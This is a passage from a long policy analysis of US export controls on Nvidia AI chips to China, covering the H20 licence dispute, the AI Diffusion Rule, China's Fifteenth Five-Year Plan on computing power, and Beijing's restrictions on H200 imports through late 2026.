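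That distinction became harder to maintain as training changed. In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed how much models could improve by reasoning at length before answering. Developers train such models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding good attempts, and most of the work in those attempts is inference. They also use finished models to write training text for new ones. IFP argued that the H20 therefore helped Chinese companies develop leading models as well as run them. It proposed that BIS either add memory bandwidth to its tests or restrict any data-centre chip packaged with memory that BIS already controlled when sold separately.

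### The licence requirement and the 15% deal

By early 2025 China had roughly 1 million H20s, and its companies had ordered 1.3 million more. IFP argued that these orders were probably already illegal, because exporters could not sell even unrestricted chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer. It calculated that a data centre with more than about 2,700 H20s would count as a supercomputer. To comply, the buyers would have had to spread the new chips over almost 500 sites, which made little sense for AI work.

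In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in supercomputers. Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The requirement mainly affected AI. Its legal basis was a little odd, because simulations of weapons and other physical systems traditionally use 64-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware reports that the H20 is 34 to 67 times slower than the H100 at 64-bit calculations.

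The block on sales lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would allow sales again, and in August BIS approved licences for the H20 and the MI308, a comparable chip from the American company AMD. Both companies agreed to give the US government 15% of the proceeds.

The Congressional Research Service identifies two possible legal problems with this arrangement. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing export licences. Several senators objected to the sales themselves. Former officials worried about the precedent, because Washington had previously refused to negotiate with Beijing over controls it justified on security grounds. During the same months, BIS reportedly held back new measures against China to protect trade talks, and it lifted a restriction on chip-design software after China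 agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets.

Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks, argued that Chinese developers would otherwise move to Chinese chips and software. US officials spoke of keeping them "addicted" to American technology, which displeased the Chinese government. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20's security and urged companies to avoid the chip, so the new licences led to few sales.

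### The AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies could still obtain restricted chips by smuggling them through other countries, or use them there by renting. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule to limit both. It divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips without a licence.
- Most other countries, including friendly ones such as Israel and Poland, faced limits on how much total computing power they could import. Approved data centres could receive chips under a general authorisation.
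- China, Russia and North Korea would almost always be refused.

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced American models, since a Chinese company with a copy of the weights would not need to train the model itself.

Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. On the same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because it believed Huawei had developed them in breach of those controls. In July, the White House published an AI plan that promoted exports of American chips, models and software to allied countries.

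The Diffusion Rule would have made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips abroad by limiting purchases in most of the world, even by buyers with no connection to China. The Trump administration preferred to have those buyers use American chips, and accepted that Chinese companies would keep some access.

### The military reason for the controls

US officials have justified the controls mainly on military grounds. Their argument has four premises: AI is useful to armed forces, the most useful systems need advanced chips, the United States can't sell those chips to Chinese companies while keeping them from the Chinese military, and the benefits of stopping the sales outweigh the drawbacks.

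**AI is useful to armed forces.** In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asserted that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and planning, improve electronic warfare, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The 2023 revision added target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks to the list. Triolo replies in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that no military is known to have gained a decisive new capability from generative AI. But AI could be worth denying to a rival even if it isn't decisive. Triolo also notes that leading American AI companies work openly with the US military and intelligence services, which suggests that armed forces find the technology useful.

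It is harder to establish that the most useful military systems need advanced chips, because many weapons run on older chips that the AI rules don't cover. BIS's argument depends more on large models, which companies train on advanced chips and which could help with planning or weapons design. Even if this is right, the Chinese military could probably get enough chips for its own projects, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s would be less than 1% of the estimated stock in China. National limits on chips are more likely to affect the military indirectly, by slowing the civilian companies whose models it might use.

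**The United States can't separate civilian from military users.** China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to let the armed forces benefit from civilian technology and research. BIS said this made it harder to tell which goods were for military use, and the Congressional Research Service says US officials have had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. Triolo considers the policy vague and says that other countries' armed forces also draw on civilian technology. He sees no evidence that DeepSeek directly supports the Chinese government. Even if he is right, DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a military laboratory could use them without the company's help, and checks on who buys the chips would not prevent this.

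The public evidence of military use is limited. BIS pointed to Chinese organisations it had already put on the Entity List: four in 2015 over supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", five in 2019 over advanced supercomputing and military ties, and seven in 2021 over support for military modernisation. These listings record the US government's conclusions but include little of the evidence behind them.

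Procurement records show that Chinese military buyers wanted American chips and could get some. In 2022 researchers at Georgetown University examined Chinese military contracts from 2020 and could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Reuters reported in January 2024, based on tender documents, that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of Nvidia chips after the ban. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which has close ties to the military, bought six A100s. The records don't show that the military needed thousands of these chips, or what it did with the ones it bought.

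Triolo says that the US government never did a cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 controls. Companies argued in their comments on the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not judge its economic effects without more input from industry. BIS answered that it had consulted its technical advisers but had to act quickly, because a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

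Some of the controls' drawbacks are clear. Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. Triolo also lists China's retaliation as a drawback, especially the licences it has required since April 2025 for exports of seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. All American missile guidance systems contain such magnets. But China announced this measure two days after the United States imposed large new tariffs, so the chip controls can be only part of the reason for it.

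The main benefit of the rules is that China has much less computing power than it would otherwise have. McGuire considers this sufficient, since he describes the aim as maximising the American lead in AI. No one has publicly measured how much, if at all, the rules have weakened the Chinese military.

### Containment and the "small yard"

The Chinese government says the military argument is a pretext. When the first rule came out in October 2022, the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies and preserve its technological dominance. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said Western countries led by the United States were pursuing all-round containment of China.

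American statements lend the Chinese objection some support. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies, a goal that goes well beyond denying China particular weapons. The debate over the H20 extended to China's economy. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* opposed the sales partly because the chips would let China get "substantially greater economic value from existing technology". Leicht warned that banning a chip sold for inference would suggest Washington now wanted to hold back China's general growth. On this point the Chinese objection is stronger against the 2025 restriction than against the 2022 rule.

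The military concern may still be sincere. Beijing makes the same kind of argument about its own exports. In October 2025, according to Triolo, a senior Chinese trade official said that China could not have its rare earths "coming back to us in missile guidance systems".

Sullivan promised to limit the controls to a "small yard" of critical technologies with a "high fence". Triolo, who advises companies on China at a consulting firm, thinks the yard has become enormous. He points out that officials have applied the idea to chips, chipmaking equipment, biotechnology and green technology, and have put more than a thousand Chinese firms on the Entity List since 2022. The controls have also affected companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The 2023 revision widened the AI chip controls themselves to cover weaker data-centre chips and require notifications for some high-end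 gaming chips.

Triolo also objects that the limits stay fixed while chips improve. The TPP threshold was 4,800 in both 2022 and 2025, though by 2025 Nvidia's best chips were many times faster than the A100. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the gap between Nvidia's best restricted and unrestricted chips had reached 23.6 times. Triolo would prefer a limit that rises as chips improve, so that only the newest generation or two remain restricted.

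Supporters of the controls say a fixed limit is meant to produce this growing gap. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that the United States should maintain the pressure until American technology is established in markets around the world. It also calls for exported chips to report their location, which would tighten the controls without extending them to more technology and might make it safer to sell to other countries. This is a reasonable answer to smuggling, but it doesn't address Triolo's complaint that the controls already cover too much.

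A sliding scale has a serious drawback that Triolo says little about. If China could always buy chips one generation behind the best, its total computing power could grow almost as fast as America's, and any military benefit would grow with it. A fixed limit avoids this, but only while China can't make or smuggle in enough chips. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It recommends that the United States and its partners also control access to models.

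The US government moved toward Triolo's position in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this could cut the gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

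## Development and security in the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

Chinese officials drafted the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan while Washington was tightening and then loosening its chip rules. The plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, sets the government's priorities until 2030. Its treatment of computing power follows a principle Xi Jinping has promoted since 2014, that China must plan economic development and national security together. This principle helps explain why Beijing wants far more AI chips but is wary of getting them from an American company.

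### Two claims about development and security

In 1992 Deng Xiaoping rallied the Communist Party around the slogan "Development is the fixed principle", and for about three decades officials treated economic growth as their main task. The Center for Strategic Translation's *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought*, an annotated translation of an essay by a Chinese official, traces how Xi changed that priority.

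Xi presented a "holistic" concept of national security in April 2014, at the first meeting of a new National Security Commission. The official English text, Xi's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), lists eleven kinds of security, including economic security, information security, and science and technology as well as military and political security. Including technology meant that a shortage of chips could also be treated as a national security problem.

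In the same speech, Xi said that development is the foundation of security, since a wealthy country can build a strong army. He also said that security is a precondition for development, since a country needs protection to prosper.

The new wording took years to spread. At first it appeared mainly in security documents, and the 2016 five-year plan left it out, which the Center's editors think may show the limits of Xi's power during his first term. The 2021 plan was the first to give the principle its own section. A few months before that plan, Chen Wenqing, then the head of China's main intelligence agency, defended the principle in the *People's Daily*. He compared development and security to the two wheels of a cart and warned that "their separation leads to weakness." The editors find his essay somewhat self-serving, because the principle gave security officials like Chen a bigger say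 in economic planning, which may be its most important practical effect.

The principle is much less useful as a guide to particular decisions. According to Xi's two claims, development and security each require the other, so China needs both. But an official can't work out from those claims how much growth to give up for a safer supply of some product.

The national security white paper of May 2025, which Foreign Languages Press (2025) published in Chinese and English, contains support for both sides of such an argument. It calls development China's "primary task" and national security its "top priority". The Chinese text repeats Deng's slogan and adds that security is a fixed principle too, a parallel that the English version doesn't preserve. An official who wanted to import Nvidia chips could quote the Chinese line that a failure to develop is the greatest insecurity, while a colleague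 who wanted to block the imports could quote the line that there is no high-quality development without a high level of security.

Computing power matters for both development and security. Factories, banks and government offices need it to run AI models, so a shortage holds back development. It is also a security concern because a rival can cut off the supply. When the United States blocked sales of the H20 chip in April 2025, Chinese companies that had planned their data centres around it abruptly lost their supply and could not know when sales would resume.

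China's answer to this kind of dependence is self-reliance. Official documents often use the phrase *zizhu kekong*, which translators render as "self-reliant and controllable" or "autonomously controllable". It roughly means that China can make, maintain and keep improving a product without a foreign government's permission. The white paper lists high-end chips, industrial software and crop seeds among the core technologies in which China needs breakthroughs. It also commits China to balancing self-reliance with openness and to taking an active part in the international division of labour.

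### From the 2017 AI plan to "AI Plus"

China wanted its own AI chips well before the United States restricted its access to foreign ones. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced AI by 2020, make significant breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world by 2030 (China Justice Observer, 2017).

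The State Council also described China's position on national security and international competition as "complex", according to Shine's *China eyes AI leadership globally*, a news report from the time. The council listed a lack of high-end chips among the problems to fix. The first US controls on AI chips for China as a whole came five years later, so they can't be the original reason China pursued self-reliance, although they have made it much more urgent.

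The Politburo, the small group of leaders at the top of the Communist Party, held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and on 25 April 2025. At each session, an expert lectured and Xi then gave a speech. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told the leaders to concentrate on mastering "high-end microchips and foundational software", to build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, and to keep AI work "strongly oriented toward applications". The US government had blocked Nvidia's H20 chip earlier that month, and the newsletter Sinocism read Xi's remarks as "more bad news for Nvidia in China".

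Four months later the government turned the emphasis on applications into a programme, usually called "AI Plus". The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets adoption targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices. One of its points covers compute, with promises to support AI chips and the software they need, speed up progress on very large computing clusters, and make the national computing network more complete.

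In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an article for the German research institute MERICS, Arcesati regards the adoption figures as aspirations meant to show officials and companies where Beijing wants them to put their effort.

Even as an aspiration, AI Plus could make the chip shortage worse, because every new user adds to the demand for inference. If use tripled from the level ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 and nothing became more efficient, inference would need about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or more than 70% of the chips ChinaTalk thinks are inside the country. The real figure would be lower, because models are very quickly becoming more efficient to run. But Beijing is encouraging the whole economy to use AI before Chinese factories can make enough chips for it.

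### The plan on computing power

The last of the six core principles in the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is that China should "consolidate security in the course of development and pursue development in a secure environment". EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, has translated the plan in full.

Chapter 12 covers computing power, algorithms and data. It promises a stronger supply of "high-performance and high-quality intelligent computing resources", where "intelligent computing" is the Chinese term for AI computing. The plan includes these instruments:

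| Instrument | What officials would do |
|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Expand the national hubs and study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" clusters, which could train the largest models |
| State purchase and leasing | Buy computing services with public money and encourage users to lease capacity |
| Lower costs for small firms | Make compute cheaper for small and medium-sized companies and easier for everyone to get |
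| Joint siting with green power | Plan data centres together with low-carbon electricity |
| Monitoring and scheduling | Track capacity across the country and match it to demand through the national computing network |
| "Model–chip–cloud–application" coordination | Get model developers, chip designers, cloud companies and software makers to fit their products to one another |

Coordination between models and chips matters most for self-reliance. A developer who designs a model for Huawei's chips from the start can avoid some of the trouble of moving it to them later.

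Some companies have already begun to do this. Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, that the start-up Zhipu optimised its models for Chinese chips before the plan was final. Large public contracts had in effect required it.

Most of the instruments in chapter 12 would help China get more work out of the chips it has, and none of them produces chips. Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, thinks this is deliberate. In the same collection, Schaefer argues that advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem and that the state can do little more to speed it up but can do a lot to reduce waste. Many state companies and government agencies run small data centres of their own instead of renting from large cloud providers. A state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%,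 against roughly 60% in the United States. Local governments have also built data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. This waste probably explains why the chapter provides for "orderly" development and only moderate expansion outside the hubs.

A later chapter proposes exploring "offshore computing power infrastructure" as part of digital cooperation with other countries. It doesn't specify whether this means data centres Chinese companies build abroad or capacity they rent there.

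### The plan on chips and economic security

The strongest language about chips is in chapter 8, on core technologies. Planners intend to use "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in six fields, with integrated circuits listed first. Other passages cover advanced manufacturing processes, "high-performance processors and high-density memory", and AI chips with reliable software. High-density memory presumably includes HBM, which China needs as badly as it needs better processors.

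The plan doesn't set out how many chips China should make, how good they should be or when they should be ready. In the DigiChina collection, Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown's CSET, calls the plan's innovation policy "long on aspirations and short on specifics". The description also fits the passages on chips.

Chips are also missing from the chapter on economic security, which covers food, energy and minerals, finance, and cybersecurity. The chapter has a fairly clear rule for grain, under which China produces most of its own to maintain "basic self-sufficiency" and allows "moderate imports". The plan's table of main indicators has binding targets for grain and energy production capacity, but no target of any kind for computing power. One likely reason is that China already grows most of its grain, while a binding target for advanced chips would carry a high risk of public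 failure. Without a similar rule for chips, officials have to decide case by case how many foreign chips are acceptable.

Other parts of the plan are more openly about conflict with the United States. In Chapter 51, Beijing promises stronger efforts against sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for laws that a country applies to companies abroad, such as the US foreign direct product rules. In Chapter 4, it aims to strengthen China's advantages in rare earths, so it wants to rely less on other countries while they continue to rely on China. In *China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction*, a Chatham House article about the plan's draft framework, Yu (2025) sees in the framework a belief that global power depends partly on the ability "to close the gates when necessary".

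The plan also lends some support to American officials' military argument. Chapter 56 calls for a better channel for the armed forces to adopt advanced civilian technology. It doesn't mention AI chips, but Chapter 55 calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces", which would need some form of AI.

### What changed from the 2021 plan

The new plan gives AI far more attention than the last one. In the DigiChina collection, Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

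The numerical targets have changed less. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, reports that the target for the core digital industries' share of GDP has risen from 10% to 12.5%. The target for annual growth in research and development spending is still more than 7%.

In the same collection, Triolo attributes the difference to timing. Officials wrote the 2021 plan before the broad US chip controls and before generative AI became the main field of technological competition. They already prioritised chips and AI, but as part of ordinary industrial modernisation. The 2021 plan also had a section on development and security, but in the 2026 plan officials treat chips, software, data centres and applications as one system, which China should be able to run under foreign pressure.

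### Buying foreign chips or refusing them

A Chinese AI company that wants more compute quickly will usually want to buy it from Nvidia, if both governments allow the sale. Buying the chips helps development now. The case for refusing them is that it protects security later, but it isn't obvious how, because chips keep working after Washington bans further sales. DeepSeek could keep using its H800s after the United States restricted exports of the chip in 2023. A large stock of American chips would therefore leave China stronger even if it could never buy more.

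The main drawback of buying Nvidia chips is the harm to Chinese chip designers, who need customers to fund the next generation of chips and outside engineers to find faults and write software. As data centres fill up with Nvidia chips, developers write more code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it harder to switch to another. Chinese regulators also worry about the security of Nvidia's chips.

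By refusing foreign chips, China accepts less compute today in the hope of having better chips of its own in a few years. Whether this works depends largely on what holds Chinese chipmakers back. If they lack customers, a ban on foreign chips would bring them orders and they could expand. If they lack advanced memory or manufacturing equipment, they probably already sell nearly everything they can make, so a ban would not increase their output for several years and would worsen the shortage.

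The evidence suggests that Huawei is limited mainly by supply, especially of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But software improves as more people use it, even when few chips are made. Beijing therefore has a better case for getting developers to work with Chinese chips than for stopping them from also buying American ones.

Price incentives could help with this, but probably wouldn't be enough on their own. Sun notes that the Finance Ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for public contracts. A Chinese bid of 120 million yuan would then count as 96 million and beat a foreign bid of 100 million. The discount is small compared with Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per dollar, but it could decide more contracts for inference, where Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in value for money.

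Washington's reversals on the H20 have strengthened the argument for refusing American chips. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the supply might stop again once Chinese companies depended on it.

### Which aim comes first

Chinese officials say that neither development nor security takes priority. Chen wrote that one "cannot be prioritized at the expense of the other". But Chen also called development the Party's top priority in the same essay, and the new plan still describes economic development as the government's "central task".

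Outside analysts are more willing to choose between development and security. Yu considers their equal ranking a major change, because every five-year plan since 1978 had put growth first. Triolo goes a little further, calling the new plan "sharper" and "more security-driven" than the last. He also thinks AI has become the organising idea for a broad transformation of industry, so he sees the concern for security as mainly affecting how China develops.

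Kreab sees the opposite shift, from self-sufficiency in chips as the main measure of success to the use of AI throughout the economy. The long chapters on AI applications fit this reading, but the chapter on core technologies shows that planners haven't lowered their ambitions for chips.

Chorzempa compares the plan with the US government's AI Action Plan and finds them strikingly similar. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and try to speed up its development and use. The biggest difference is the role of the state, since Washington wants to remove regulations while Beijing wants to organise the supply of chips, computing networks and data. If a government sees AI as crucial to strategic competition, developing it is itself a security goal, so it makes less sense to ask whether development or security comes first. But China still has to choose between them when it can buy foreign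 chips, because buying them would speed up AI development and also prolong its dependence on foreign suppliers.

Schaefer's reading leaves much less conflict between development and security, because a country that uses its chips more efficiently gains whether or not it can import more. The plan's emphasis on applications may also reduce the conflict. Costigan, an independent writer who also contributed to the DigiChina collection, points out that the plan covers practical uses at length but mentions general-purpose AI only as something to explore. Practical uses mostly need inference, and Chinese chips are a better substitute for foreign ones in inference than in training.

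Arcesati gives the most specific answer. Writing before the legislature adopted the plan, she argued that self-reliance remained Beijing's top goal, but that a "mix-and-match strategy" was emerging in which companies could use foreign chips for more advanced tasks while Huawei and others caught up. Her reading fits the evidence best because it explains both why Xi showed little enthusiasm when Washington approved the H200 and why Beijing hasn't banned American chips outright. Unlike the other readings, it also implies that Beijing will let selected companies buy foreign chips for their hardest work and push everyone else toward Chinese ones.

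## The H200: allowed by Washington, held back by Beijing

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Over the next eleven months the Chinese government let in tens of thousands of these chips and kept out hundreds of thousands more. It had started steering companies away from Nvidia in the summer of 2025, when Washington allowed sales of the much weaker H20 to resume.

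### Beijing's instructions on the H20

On 15 July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, explained on television why the United States was willing to sell the H20 to China. He said China would not get America's best, second-best or third-best chip, but would get enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, citing the Financial Times. Talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, when Britain forced China to legalise opium and took Hong Kong.

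Within a week the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, cited security concerns and told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new H20 orders. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, calls this "window guidance", an informal instruction that officials give companies without publishing a rule.

The regulator also publicly summoned Nvidia on 31 July over concerns that someone could track H20s or turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. American proposals to make exported chips report their location made the concern easier to understand.

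In August, authorities sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September, the regulator told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the US limits, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The instruction came days after Beijing found that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law, according to Gordon's *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (2025).

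Beijing's official reason was security, which is reasonable for government systems but less convincing as the only reason for telling ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying chips for commercial services. Tom's Hardware reports that the government told Chinese data centres to buy at least half of their AI chips from domestic makers, which suggests that Beijing also wanted to move orders to companies like Huawei.

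### The US decision and the January rule

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The permission excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). The US government would collect 25% of the sales. *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (ARY News, 2025) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. In July, less than five months before the announcement, Lutnick had said that China would not get the second best.

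The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the details and took effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider applications case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. Nvidia's B300 has almost four times the H200's TPP and is far outside them. The 2022 and 2023 thresholds did not cover memory.

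The exporter must also certify or show that:

- US customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and the exports will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- Exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- No military or intelligence user will receive the chips or have remote access to them.
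- The buyer will screen its cloud customers, and the exporter will give the US government a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States.

One condition bars cloud providers from transferring the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the application, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s. Many Chinese AI developers routinely publish their models' weights, so the condition could matter a lot to them.

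The rule's introduction bases the 50% cap on the amount of product shipped, while the binding text bases it on total TPP. Both give the same limit for the H200, because every H200 has the same TPP. The period covered matters more, because the binding text counts US shipments from the chip's launch until the date of the application, and American customers bought most of their H200s before 2026. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 together fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The cap therefore allows a large initial sale but will hardly grow after that. IFP estimates that it permits between 787,000 and 1 million H200s.

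The laboratory test also helps the US government collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses. It also rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, this leaves a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

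For a chip with a declared value of $27,000, the tariff would be $6,750. The government may have chosen an import tariff because it avoids, at least in form, the constitutional problem with the 15% deal on the H20.

### Licences without deliveries

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. At about $27,000 each, the orders were worth some $54 billion.

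On 13 January, the day Washington released its rule, Chinese officials called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. The same week, customs authorities told their agents that the chips could not enter the country. One person who knew about the instructions called them "basically a ban for now", according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

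Officials did not define "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* cites university research laboratories as buyers that might still get approval. Less than a week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Beijing would soon let companies buy the H200 for commercial use and bar it only from the military, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure. Officials were also considering a quota of Chinese chips that H200 buyers would have to purchase, according to The Decoder.

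According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Reuters reported later in January that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, with the first going to three internet companies. Nvidia made about 250,000 more, then stopped production in early March because the import approvals had not come. In mid-March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China had given its approval and production would restart.

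By mid-May, Chinese companies still had not received any chips. Washington had by then licensed about ten firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 each, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The total would be at most about 750,000 chips, slightly less than IFP's lowest estimate of the cap. Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that month to try to break the deadlock.

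Beijing loosened its position in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, has to approve each purchase. It wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which has too little electricity to run them. Running the roughly 500,000 H200s that Nvidia was holding at the time would take almost 700 megawatts.

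### The chips in Hong Kong

In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. The report, which AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), attributes the figure to two unnamed people. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and small quantities had entered through intermediaries. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

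These chips, equal to about 155,000 B300s, would increase ChinaTalk's estimate of the AI computing power inside China by a third. China could use them without any change in US rules or any advance in its own chip manufacturing, and Beijing is responsible for most of the delay, at least for the licensed buyers.

The delay is expensive for companies that need chips now. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to AsiaOne. That was three times the price a year earlier. Eight H200s would cost about $216,000 at the price in the licensed orders, though a server also contains other parts.

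Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors this on 17 November and said the company's forecast included no such shipments. She also said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

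At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, while the stock in Hong Kong would cost $16 billion. In mid-July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped under the licences, so Nvidia can't have sold most of the stock before that quarter either. Nvidia or its distributors therefore probably still own most of the chips in Hong Kong.

Kress didn't say why shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. They most likely stopped because there was little point in adding to a stock that Beijing would not let in, but a private change in US licensing can't be ruled out. Kress had replaced Huang the week before. Huang had lobbied Washington for months to allow the H200, so the sales lost their most prominent advocate when he resigned. AsiaOne does not report any link between his resignation and the halt.

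### What is known about each government's motives

The US government has given several reasons for the sales. Trump wrote that they would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Lutnick had made a similar argument about the H20 in blunter terms.

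The decision to allow H200 sales may also have been a concession to Beijing. Trump announced it after trade negotiations and a summit with Xi Jinping, and wrote that Xi had "responded positively", but neither government has described the chips as part of a deal.

Much less is on record about Beijing's motives. Almost everything known about its restrictions on the H200 comes from unnamed people speaking to reporters. The ministries involved did not answer Reuters' questions, and officials gave the companies no reasons in January. The Standard wrote at the time that Beijing might want to protect Chinese chip companies, might not have made up its mind, or might be using the chips as leverage in talks with Washington. Lutnick later said that Beijing was protecting its chip industry and avoiding dependence on the United States, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance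 reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. He had an interest in blaming Beijing for the missing sales, but his explanation may well be right.

Beijing's later actions support the first explanation. In July, according to The Information, officials expected to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, all for training, and wanted companies to give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Treating the two uses differently would help protect Chinese chipmakers, because Huawei's chips are a much better substitute for Nvidia's in inference than in training. Beijing would have had no particular reason to do so if it only wanted leverage. The July policy is also close to the mix-and-match strategy that Arcesati described, and is an example of officials applying the principle of planning development and security together.

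Leverage may still have been a secondary motive. The first deliveries came a few months after Trump's visit to Beijing, but no public evidence connects the two.

### How much the sales would add

Critics in the United States worry mainly about how much the H200 would help Chinese AI developers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the 50% cap would allow the sale of about 890,000 chips and that this would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline.

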